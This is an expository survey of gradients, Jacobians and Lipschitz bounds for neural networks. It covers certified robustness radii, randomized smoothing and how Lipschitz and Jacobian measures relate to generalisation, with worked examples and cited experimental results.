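# Verifying the gradients and Jacobians of neural networks: Lipschitz bounds and sensitivity guarantees

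## What gradients, Jacobians and Lipschitz constants measure

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as a score for each possible class. The Jacobian of a network at a given input is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The entry in row k and column j is the rate at which output k changes as input j changes. If the network has only one output, the Jacobian has a single row, usually called the gradient. The Lipschitz constant condenses these rates into one number, the smallest L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input.

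*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down a first version in 1864 while studying Fourier series. Interest in the Lipschitz constants of neural networks grew out of *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made an image classifier err by altering pictures too slightly for a person to notice. They named such inputs adversarial examples. For AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, the alterations averaged about 0.0065 per pixel (root mean square) over 64 images, and AlexNet classified all the altered pictures printed in the paper as "ostrich". Looking for an explanation, the researchers treated the network as a chain of layers and computed, for each layer, an upper limit on how much it can stretch the difference between two inputs.

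### A ReLU network and its Jacobian

The standard test case for this kind of analysis is the feed-forward ReLU network. It alternates two operations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. Then the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(z, 0), replaces every negative entry by zero. Starting from h₀ = x, layer i computes

zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and hᵢ = relu(zᵢ),

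except that the last layer, layer n, has no relu and its zₙ is the output. Convolutional networks fit the same description, as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, point out, because a convolution is a linear operation too.

Each hidden unit is on if its entry of zᵢ is positive and off if it is negative. A unit that is on passes changes through unaltered and a unit that is off blocks them, so the chain rule gives a simple product:

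J(x) = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ D₁ W₁.

Here Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of layer i that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. J(x) stays the same as long as no unit switches. The input space therefore splits into regions, and on each the network is a linear function plus a constant.

A very small network shows all of this:

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1).

The example network has one input, two hidden units and one output. The hidden weights are (1, 1), the hidden biases are 0 and −1, and the output weights are (1, −1). To the left of 0, both units are off and f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on and f(x) = x. To the right of 1, both units are on and the second cancels further growth in the first, so f(x) = 1. The slopes on these three intervals are 0, 1 and 0.

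### Norms, regions and bounds

With several inputs and outputs, "the change in the input" has no single meaning until someone picks a norm, that is, a way of measuring the size of a vector. Two norms matter most here. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The maximum norm is the largest entry in absolute value. Once an input norm and an output norm are fixed, the Lipschitz constant of f over a region X is

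L(f, X) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖,

where the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over all pairs of different points x and y in X.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear map x ↦ Wx is the matrix norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. With Euclidean norms on both sides, this is the spectral norm, which equals the largest singular value of W. With maximum norms on both sides, it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W. The Jacobian of a network with one output has a single row, the gradient, so the first norm is the gradient's Euclidean length and the second is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

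The choice of norm can change the Lipschitz constant a lot. Take an image of 784 pixels and a single output whose gradient is 0.01 in every entry. The Euclidean constant is 0.28, and the maximum-norm constant is 7.84, which is 28 times as large. Both are correct, but the maximum norm limits each pixel's change separately, so every pixel can change by the full amount at once, while the Euclidean norm limits the combined change across all pixels. A Lipschitz constant therefore means little unless its norms are stated, and comparisons between methods that use different norms need care.

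A global Lipschitz constant holds for all pairs of inputs, while a local constant holds only for pairs inside a stated region, typically a small box or ball around one input. The ramp function has global constant 1, but its local constant between 2 and 3 is 0 because the function is flat there. A local constant is never larger than the global one and is more relevant to questions about small disturbances of a particular image, but each new image requires a new computation.

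Exact Lipschitz constants are hard to compute for networks of practical size, so most methods return a bound. If U is a proven upper bound on the constant L, an input change of size r moves the output by at most U times r, even if nobody has tested that change. A lower bound gives no such guarantee, because the function may be steeper somewhere else. Lower bounds are easy to get, since L must be at least the ratio of output change to input change for any two distinct inputs. For example, the ramp function has slope 1 on only a twentieth of the interval from −10 to 10 and slope 0 on the rest. Someone who checks its slope at 20 random points in that interval has a 36% chance of seeing only zeros, and might conclude that the output does not respond to the input at all. Lower bounds are still useful because they limit how far an upper bound can exceed L.

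Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, sort existing methods for estimating the Lipschitz constant into those that give lower bounds, upper bounds, exact values and heuristic estimates. A heuristic estimate may be above or below the true value, so it cannot support a guarantee even when it is close. A method that never issues a false guarantee is called "sound".

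### The constant as the largest Jacobian norm

The definition of L compares pairs of points, which is awkward to work with. For a smooth function on an open convex region, L equals the supremum of the Jacobian's norm over that region, which is a classical result. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) proves it for one output. The change in the output from x to y is the integral of its rate of change along the straight line between them. Per unit of distance, this rate is at most the supremum of the gradient norm, so L cannot exceed that supremum. L cannot be smaller either, because at a point where the gradient norm is close to the supremum, a tiny step in the steepest direction changes the output at nearly that rate.

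The region must be convex so that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Jordan and Dimakis omitted this condition from their version of the theorem although their proof uses it, as Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) noted in a footnote to *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*. The ramp function shows why the condition is needed. Suppose the region consists of the open intervals (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The function is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, so its slope is 0 throughout the region and the largest gradient norm is 0. But two points on either side of the gap can be barely more than 1 apart while their outputs differ by 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Boxes and balls are convex, so the omission does little harm in practice, but a non-convex region could lead to a false guarantee.

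ReLU networks have kinks, which raise a second difficulty. At x = 0, the ramp function has slope 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so it has no derivative there. The usual solution is the Clarke Jacobian, the set of all limits of Jacobians at smooth points approaching x, together with every weighted average of those limits. At a smooth point of a ReLU network, this set contains only the ordinary Jacobian. At a kink of a piecewise-linear function with one output, it consists of all weighted averages of the gradients of the regions that meet there, as *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) proves. For the ramp function, the Clarke Jacobian is the interval [0, 1] at 0 and the single value 1 at x = 1.

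With this in hand, Jordan and Dimakis proved the general theorem. For any Lipschitz function on an open region (convex, with the correction), and for any choice of input and output norm,

L(f, X) = the supremum of ‖G‖ over all matrices G in the Clarke Jacobians at points of X.

Earlier results covered only smooth functions with a single output, which excludes nearly every ReLU classifier. The proof that extends these results relies on Rademacher's theorem, which states that a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of measure zero.

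The norm of an average of matrices is at most the largest norm among them, so a kink can't raise the supremum above the largest value in the neighbouring regions. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) concludes that a search may skip the kinks. For a ReLU network, the supremum can then be found in finitely many steps by listing the regions that overlap X, computing the matrix product for each, and keeping the largest norm. For example, the ramp function has three regions with slopes 0, 1 and 0, so its exact global constant is 1. A large network, however, can have far too many regions to list.

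### Automatic differentiation at a kink

Kinks can cause problems in software even if they don't affect the theorem. Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow compute Jacobians by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. This requires a value for the slope of relu at exactly zero. Any number from 0 to 1 is defensible, and both libraries use 0.

Jordan and Dimakis give an example where this fails. The expression

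2x − relu(x) + relu(−x)

equals x for every x. Its slope is 1 everywhere, and its Clarke Jacobian at zero contains only the number 1. PyTorch sets both relu slopes to 0 at that point, keeps the 2 from the first term, and returns a slope of 2. Anyone who took the largest slope that PyTorch reports, with zero among the test inputs, would get twice the true Lipschitz constant.

Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, attribute the problem to automatic differentiation acting on programs rather than functions. They wrote relu in three equivalent ways in TensorFlow and got slopes of 0, 1 and 1/2 at zero. Subtracting one version from another gives a function that is always 0 but has a reported slope of 1 at zero. Subtracting that function from x gives the identity, with a reported slope of 0 at zero. The reported slope can therefore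 be too high or too low. This error also undermines the simplest lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because, as Nazarov and colleagues observe, sampled Jacobian norms are guaranteed not to exceed the true constant only if the software's answers lie in the Clarke Jacobian.

This is a minor concern for most networks. Jordan and Dimakis define a condition called general position, which limits how the switching points of different units may coincide. When it holds, the chain rule gives an element of the Clarke Jacobian at every input, whichever slope between 0 and 1 the software uses for relu at zero. The settings of the weights and biases that violate the condition have measure zero. The rewritten identity violates it because both of its relus switch at the same input, whereas the ramp function satisfies it because its relus switch at 0 and at 1. A related theorem in *Numerical influence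 of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) shows that backpropagation returns the true gradient almost everywhere. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a ReLU network with random weights can hit a kink with positive probability at a random input, as illustrated by an experiment cited in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025).

A verification method can avoid the problem by carrying the whole interval [0, 1] through the chain rule instead of a single value. For the rewritten identity, this gives 2 − [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [0, 2], which contains the right answer and many wrong ones. This is typical because the chain rule for Clarke Jacobians is generally an inclusion, not an equality. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) illustrates this with |t| − |t|, which is always 0 and has slope 0, although treating the two terms separately at t = 0 allows every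 slope from −2 to 2. An upper bound based on such intervals is sound but can be loose.

### The composition rule and the product bound

One upper bound needs no derivatives and no search over regions. If f stretches differences by a factor of at most A, and g by at most B, then g applied after f stretches them by at most A times B. A linear layer contributes its matrix norm, since the biases cancel when one output is subtracted from another. The relu contributes a factor of 1, in the Euclidean norm and the maximum norm alike. Multiplying through all the layers gives the product bound:

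L ≤ ‖Wₙ‖ × ⋯ × ‖W₁‖.

Other activation functions need their own constants. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, found that earlier papers had used 1 for both the sigmoid and the softmax, and proved that the exact values are 1/4 and 1/2, respectively. The old values still give valid bounds, but for a network with ten sigmoid layers the bound is about a million times larger than with the exact value. The same review shows that the constant of f + g is at most the constant of f plus the constant of g, which is useful for networks with skip connections.

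For the ramp function, the hidden weights (1, 1) and the output weights (1, −1) each have Euclidean norm √2, so the product bound is 2, twice the exact Lipschitz constant. With maximum norms, the factors are 1 and 2, and the bound is again 2.

The factor of two arises because the product bound multiplies the layers' worst cases whether or not they can occur together. The output layer stretches a change by its maximum factor of 1.414 only when one hidden value rises and the other falls by the same amount. That never happens in this network, because moving the input by t moves both hidden values, before the relu, by t in the same direction.

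The product bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant by any amount. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves that a ReLU network can have layers of arbitrarily large norm and a Lipschitz constant of 0. In one such variant of the ramp function, both hidden units have weight c and no bias, and the output weights are c and −c. The two units cancel, so the output is always 0, but the product bound is 2c².

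In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had only layer norms of this kind to work with. For AlexNet, they obtained upper bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The product of these bounds is about 793,000, leaving aside the network's pooling and normalisation layers. The actual ratio of output change to input change may be far smaller for every pair of images. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that small bounds guarantee that no adversarial examples can appear, but that large bounds do not show that they exist.

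## Turning a Lipschitz bound into a robustness guarantee

The Lipschitz bound needed to rule out adversarial examples depends on the input. A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. An attacker must close this gap to change the prediction, and the Lipschitz bound limits how much an input change of a given size can shrink it. Together, the margin and the bound give a certified radius, a distance from the input within which the predicted class provably stays the same.

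### Deriving the radius

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derived the radius for Euclidean distance. Suppose that L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, and that the input moves by a distance r. The list of scores then moves by at most Lr. Let a be the amount by which the winning score falls and b the amount by which some rival score rises. Both are part of the same overall change, so

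a² + b² ≤ (Lr)².

The gap between the two scores shrinks by a + b. Under this constraint, a + b is largest when a and b both equal Lr/√2, which makes the sum √2 Lr. If one score took up the whole change, the gap would shrink by only Lr. As long as the margin exceeds √2 Lr, no rival can catch up, so the class cannot change at any distance below

certified radius = margin / (√2 L) ≈ margin / (1.414 L).

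The factor of 1.414 is specific to the Euclidean norm. Brau and colleagues give a general version. For maximum norms the factor is 2, because the winning score can fall by the full Lr while the rival rises by the full Lr. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. The calculation can leave out the softmax because the softmax keeps the scores in the same order.

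This radius can be much smaller than necessary, because L also counts changes that move all the scores up or down together, which don't affect the prediction. Suppose the last layer receives two values, u and v, and computes the scores 10u + v and 10u − v. Its spectral norm is 14.1, so the formula allows for the gap changing by up to 1.414 × 14.1 = 20 per unit of change in (u, v). But the gap is 2v, which changes by at most 2, so the formula gives a radius ten times smaller than it could be.

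The remedy is to bound the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores directly. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, define such a constant for every pair of classes. If the winner leads class j by gapⱼ, and Kⱼ bounds the Lipschitz constant of that lead, then

certified radius = the smallest value of gapⱼ / Kⱼ over all rival classes j.

Adding the separate constants of the two scores would also be sound, but it assumes that the winning score falls at its maximum rate while the rival score rises at its maximum rate. In the example, each score has a constant of 10.05, and the sum of 20.1 is no improvement. Tsuzuku and colleagues get a pairwise constant with little computation by multiplying a Lipschitz bound for all layers except the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight rows in the last layer. Hein and Andriushchenko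 (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that, for a linear classifier, the pairwise radius is the exact distance to the nearest change of class.

With pairwise constants, the calculation has to cover every rival class, because the runner-up is not always the one that limits the radius. A rival that trails by 1 with a constant of 5 allows a radius of 0.2, while one that trails by 1.5 with a constant of 15 allows only 0.1.

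A classifier with two classes needs only one score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. This score is already a difference, so the radius is its absolute value divided by L, without the factor of 1.414. The ramp function becomes such a classifier if the score is f(x) − 0.5, which puts the boundary between the classes at x = 0.5. At x = 0.8 the score is 0.3, so the product bound of 2 certifies a radius of 0.15 and the exact constant of 1 certifies 0.3. The larger radius equals the true distance to the boundary because the score falls at the full rate of 1 all the way there. At x = 3 the score is 0.5, so the exact constant certifies a radius of only 0.5, although the boundary is 2.5 away, because the function is flat along most of the path.

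### Local constants

A local constant helps at x = 3. The ball of radius 1 around this point runs from 2 to 4, where the ramp function is flat, so the local constant is 0. This constant limits the score only inside the ball, so it can certify a radius of 1 and no more. Dividing 0.5 by 0 to get an infinite radius would be wrong, since the class changes at x = 0.5.

Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem includes this cap. If L_R is a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score over the ball of radius R, then

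certified radius = min(R, score / L_R).

With more than two classes, the same rule applies to the gap between the top class and each other class, and the smallest result is the certified radius. Every choice of R gives a valid radius, so one can try several and keep the largest. At x = 3, any R up to 2 certifies a radius of R. Beyond that, the ball includes part of the sloped section, so L_R jumps to 1 and the certified radius drops to 0.5. The best result is therefore 2, which is four times the radius from the global constant but still less than 2.5. It is smaller because the theorem uses the steepest slope anywhere in the ball, while an earlier step in the proof uses the average slope along the path. Between 3 and 0.5 this average is 0.2, and 0.5 / 0.2 gives exactly 2.5, but in many dimensions there are far too many paths to compute the average along each one.

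Hein and Andriushchenko measured how much a local constant improves on a global one, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They searched for the best R for each test image. For networks trained without regularisation, the radius from a global bound was on average 0.69 times the local one on MNIST and 0.22 times on CIFAR-10. The lowest ratio was 0.13, for a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse for deep networks.

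Their global figure was a product bound, so the comparison combines the looseness of that bound with the amount by which the global constant exceeds the local one. Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to separate these effects for a small convolutional network with ordinary training. Replacing their upper bound with an estimate of the true global constant made the radius 39.9 times larger. Using the local constant instead of the global one increased it by a further factor of only 1.13. The smallest adversarial change that an attack could find was 1.82 times larger than the resulting radius. They estimated both constants from the largest gradients they found, which may be too low, so the split is approximate. Still, nearly all of the loss came from the looseness of the bound. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median adversarial change was 0.97.

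Leino and colleagues make a theoretical case for global constants. They prove that if a network's local constants certify a radius of r at every input in a finite set, then another function classifies those inputs in the same way and certifies the same radius with its global constant. This function's score is proportional to the distance from the nearest boundary between classes, so it is equally steep everywhere. The theorem doesn't contradict Hein and Andriushchenko's measurements, which concern particular trained networks. As Leino and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that training will find such a function, or that anyone could compute a tight bound for it.

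### How small the bound has to be

The formula also works backwards. To certify a radius r for an input with a given margin, L can be at most margin / (1.414 r). The usual test radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Both Leino and colleagues and Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, use it. A margin of 2 then requires

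L ≤ 2 / (1.414 × 0.141) ≈ 10.

On MNIST, where both groups certify a radius of 1.58, the same margin of 2 requires L to be below 0.9. With a bound of 793,000, the product of the layer bounds for AlexNet, that margin would certify a radius of less than two millionths. The smallest possible change to one pixel value of a digital image is much larger, at 1/255, or about 0.004.

Larger margins do not help by themselves. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10, so the radius does not change. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. A standard ResNet-56, a 56-layer network with skip connections, has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but this drops to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. The margin therefore falls by an average of about 146 per unit of distance, which implies that the network's Lipschitz constant is at least about 100.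 The other classifier is a 1-Lipschitz network, whose constant cannot exceed 1 by design. Its certified radius at the same image is about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The ResNet-56 has 30 times the margin, yet its prediction changes at less than a third of the 1-Lipschitz network's certified radius. The comparison covers one image and only a two-dimensional slice of the space around it, so the ResNet-56 may have an even closer boundary in some other direction.

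### What the guarantee covers

A certified radius proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network misclassifies an image, the certificate shows only that the network gives the same wrong label to every image within that radius. A classifier that labels every input "cat" has an unlimited certified radius at every input.

For this reason, researchers usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. The "cat" classifier scores 10% on CIFAR-10, since a tenth of the test images show cats. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because a network may be stable at an input even when the method fails to prove it. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed more often.

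Certified robust accuracy can be far below accuracy under attack. Huang and colleagues tested a convolutional network with standard training on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. It classified 87.5% of the unaltered test images correctly and 32.5% under attack, but its certified robust accuracy was 0%. For a similar network on MNIST at radius 1.58, the corresponding figures were 99.0%, 45.4% and 0%. The certificate is valid but useless for networks like these. It can certify many inputs only for networks trained to have large margins and small Lipschitz bounds.

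The guarantee also applies only to the chosen distance measure. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Raising each by 1/255 brightens the picture imperceptibly but moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.217, outside the standard radius of 0.141. Changing a single number by 36/255 is much easier to see, yet falls just within that radius.

A radius certified in one norm can be converted to another, but the result is loose. After training a network for large margins, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median Euclidean radius of 1.02. The largest maximum-norm ball that fits inside a Euclidean ball of that size has a radius of only 0.036. A method designed for the maximum norm had certified a radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of test examples with the same network architecture, though it required much more computation. Finally, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding in a real program can invalidate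 the certificate.

### Randomised smoothing

Another way to get a usable Lipschitz constant is to leave the network alone and average its answers over random noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, which they call the base classifier. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and let the base classifier label the noisy copies. The smoothed classifier predicts the most frequent label. If the base classifier picks the top class with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the smoothed prediction cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

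(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.977 becomes 2. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.977 and p₂ = 0.023, the certified radius is 0.25 × (2 + 2) = 1.

This is the margin certificate in another form. Let the score of each class be Φ⁻¹ of its probability under noise. This score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier, which *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves for σ = 1. The difference between two such scores then has a constant of at most 2/σ, and Brau and colleagues show that dividing the margin by 2/σ gives the radius above.

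Cohen and colleagues' proof shows where the rate 1/σ comes from. Among all base classifiers that pick the top class with probability p₁, they look for the one whose probability drops most when the centre of the noise moves by r. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ), where Φ converts a score back to a probability, so its score falls by exactly r/σ.

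However, nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with a chance of at most 0.1% that a reported radius was too large. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, this allows for about ten false certificates. On a single graphics card, each CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds with a 110-layer network, and each image from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, took 110 seconds with a 50-layer one. The largest radius they can certify also grows more and more slowly as samples are added, and is only about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies get the same label. Raising σ increases this limit, but the noise then hides more of the picture and accuracy falls. By contrast, a network with a known global Lipschitz bound needs only one forward pass per image, and its certificate has no sampling error.

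Randomized smoothing works for base classifiers of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified robust accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images, when no other certified defence had been shown to work on that dataset. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the base network may still have adversarial examples very close to the same image.

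## What Lipschitz and Jacobian measures say about generalisation

A certified radius covers the neighbourhood of one input. Generalisation concerns inputs not used in training, and researchers usually measure it by the generalisation gap, the error rate on test data minus the error rate on training data. A function that changes slowly relative to its margins should have a small gap. Some theorems formalise this, but the bounds they give for real networks are mostly useless, and experimental results differ depending on what researchers measured.

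### Why slow change should help

If a new photograph is within the certified radius of a training photograph, the network gives both the same label. This is the simplest argument for generalisation, but it covers few new photographs because they are rarely that close to training ones. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image splits the space into more than 10⁹²⁴ boxes, and the training set has only 50,000 images.

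A better argument is based on which labels a function could have fitted. If a two-class score is at least γ at one training input and at most −γ at another, a distance s away, its Lipschitz constant L is at least 2γ/s. Random labels will often put neighbouring inputs in different classes, so only a steep function can fit them with a reasonable margin. Functions with a small ratio L/γ can fit far fewer labellings of the same inputs. If one of them fits the real labels anyway, this is unlikely to be luck, and the pattern it fits probably holds for new data.

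As with the certified radius, only the ratio of L to γ matters. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound using the margin without normalising it by L is invalid.

### The margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, turned the argument into a theorem. From here on, n is the number of training examples, and the network has k layers with weight matrices W₁, …, Wₖ and no biases. Margins now count from the correct class, so a misclassified example has a negative margin. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every such network and every γ > 0 satisfy

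test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + B R / (γ √n) + √(ln(1/δ) / n),

up to constants and logarithmic factors in the last two terms.

The first term counts training examples that the network gets wrong or only just right. Raising γ increases this count but shrinks the second term, and one may pick the best γ after training. B is the typical length of an input (the root mean square of the Euclidean norms). The last term allows for an unlucky training set and is small for large n. Everything else is in R, which Bartlett and colleagues call the spectral complexity:

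R = ‖W₁‖ × ⋯ × ‖Wₖ‖ × [ Σ (‖Wᵢ − Mᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

The first part is the product bound, and the second corrects for how widely the weights are spread within each layer. The 2,1 norm sums the Euclidean lengths of a matrix's rows, one row for each unit in the layer. The reference matrix Mᵢ must be fixed before training. Zero is a natural choice for AlexNet, and the identity suits a network with skip connections.

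The product of norms comes from the proof. Bartlett and colleagues replace the infinite set of networks with a finite list, chosen so that every network in the set has nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as some network on the list. The shorter the list, the less the set can fit by chance. They build the list layer by layer, and an approximation error in one layer can be multiplied by the norms of all later layers. They also prove a partial converse. If a set of ReLU networks is restricted only by a limit on the product of norms, its capacity to fit random signs grows in proportion to that limit, so a proof that uses only this limit cannot remove the product.

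The ramp network shows how pessimistic this is. The theorem leaves out biases, and without them the network computes relu(x) − relu(x), which is 0 everywhere. Its weights still have a product bound of 2 and a correction factor of 3.4 (with zero reference matrices), so R is 6.8.

For real networks, the bound is far too large to be useful. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has length 28, and √50,000 is 224, so the second term is below 1 only if R/γ is below 8, ignoring constants and logarithms. A bound of 1 on an error rate gives no information. Szegedy and colleagues computed layer bounds for AlexNet whose product is about 793,000. For an eight-layer network with those bounds and zero reference matrices, the correction factor is at least 8^(3/2), or about 23, so the network would need margins of more than two million to bring the second term below 1.

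Bartlett and colleagues supported their bound by showing how it varied, rather than relying on its value. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones. During training, the product of norms rose along with the generalisation gap, then kept rising after the gap had levelled off. Dividing by the margin removed this growth. The raw margins were similar for true and random labels, but after division by the spectral complexity, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels. By this measure, CIFAR-100 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. The bound therefore ranked these tasks sensibly, at least for one architecture.

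### What correlates with the gap

The main experiments on this question date from 2018 to 2023 and concern image classifiers, many of them small by present standards. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained 335,671 fully connected networks with varied widths, depths, activation functions and optimisers. They compared only the networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly, 2,160 on CIFAR-10 and 2,097 on CIFAR-100. They measured sensitivity by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), averaged over test inputs. This norm describes typical sensitivity, because if independent Gaussian noise of variance ε is added to every input value, the squared change in the output averages about ε‖J‖², where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. The spectral norm describes sensitivity in the worst direction.

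Novak and colleagues found that networks with smaller Jacobian norms had smaller generalisation gaps on all the datasets they tested. When they compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect, true rather than random labels, data augmentation, ReLUs and small training batches were each associated with both a smaller gap and a smaller Jacobian norm. The networks were also much less sensitive near training images than far from them, a difference that a global Lipschitz constant cannot capture.

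Novak and colleagues differentiated the class probabilities after the softmax, which complicates the result. They report that the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well. The softmax flattens out when the network is confident. By their approximation, the gradient of the correct class's probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. A small Jacobian norm may therefore partly reflect confidence on the test images, as well as a function that changes slowly. The same formula gives a small gradient when the network is confidently wrong, and some misclassified images did have Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

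Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to about the same training loss, varying seven training choices, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout, with three settings for each (2,187 combinations). For each measure they computed Kendall's rank correlation with the generalisation gap, which is 1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the right order and −1 if it gets every pair wrong.

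| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Spectral bound, after Bartlett and colleagues | −0.537 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 |
| Path norm | 0.373 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 |

The spectral bound ordered about 77% of the pairs wrongly. Sharpness, which measures how easily changes to the weights (not the inputs) spoil the fit to the training data, ordered about 74% correctly. Much of the spectral bound's failure comes from depth. Deeper networks generalised better in this collection, but each extra layer adds another factor to the product, and among networks that differed only in depth the correlation was −0.908. This does not contradict Bartlett and colleagues, who held the architecture fixed and changed the data. The product of norms can distinguish networks trained on random labels from those trained on true ones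 and still be a poor guide for choosing between architectures.

The product bound is also a poor estimate of the Lipschitz constant itself. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked it alongside a lower bound, the largest Jacobian norm at sampled inputs. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. A measure that loose can correlate poorly with the generalisation gap even if the true constant correlates well.

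The lower bound behaved more as the theory suggests. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. The test loss rose with width until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell as they grew wider, a pattern known as double descent. The largest sampled Jacobian norm rose and fell with the test loss, as did the average norm and the product bound.

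Between initialisation and convergence, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold in a fully connected network of width 256 trained on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional dataset, and 40-fold in one of width 65,536. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) models training as a random process and derives that the product bound grows without limit near convergence. A trained network is thus much steeper than an untrained one, even though the untrained one generalises no better than guessing. A low constant suggests good generalisation only among networks that fit their training data. Khromov and Singh's experiments with shuffled labels support this. As they shuffled more of the labels, the lower bound first rose and then fell, which they attribute to the networks no longer fitting the noise and learning a smoother function instead.

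### Bounds that grow with the training set

More training data normally reduces test error, so a bound that explains generalisation should fall too. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether bounds do this, using five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST. They trained on one example at a time until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that γ was the same for every training set size n. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43). The product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, and the margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68 despite the √n in its denominator. At these rates, ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about 2.7 and increases the bound by a factor of at least 4.8.

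The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the growth is not universal. But Nagarajan and Kolter argued that the method of proof is at fault. Nearly all such bounds rely on uniform convergence, which limits the gap between training and test error for every function in a set at once. They constructed cases, among them a linear classifier and a wide ReLU network, in which gradient descent finds functions with test error below a small ε, yet any two-sided uniform convergence bound exceeds 1 − ε. This holds even if the set contains only functions that gradient descent produces. In these cases the boundary between the classes is simple overall but has tiny irregularities that depend on the particular training set, and a worst-case bound has to account for them. The proof covers specific constructions, and Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with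 explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

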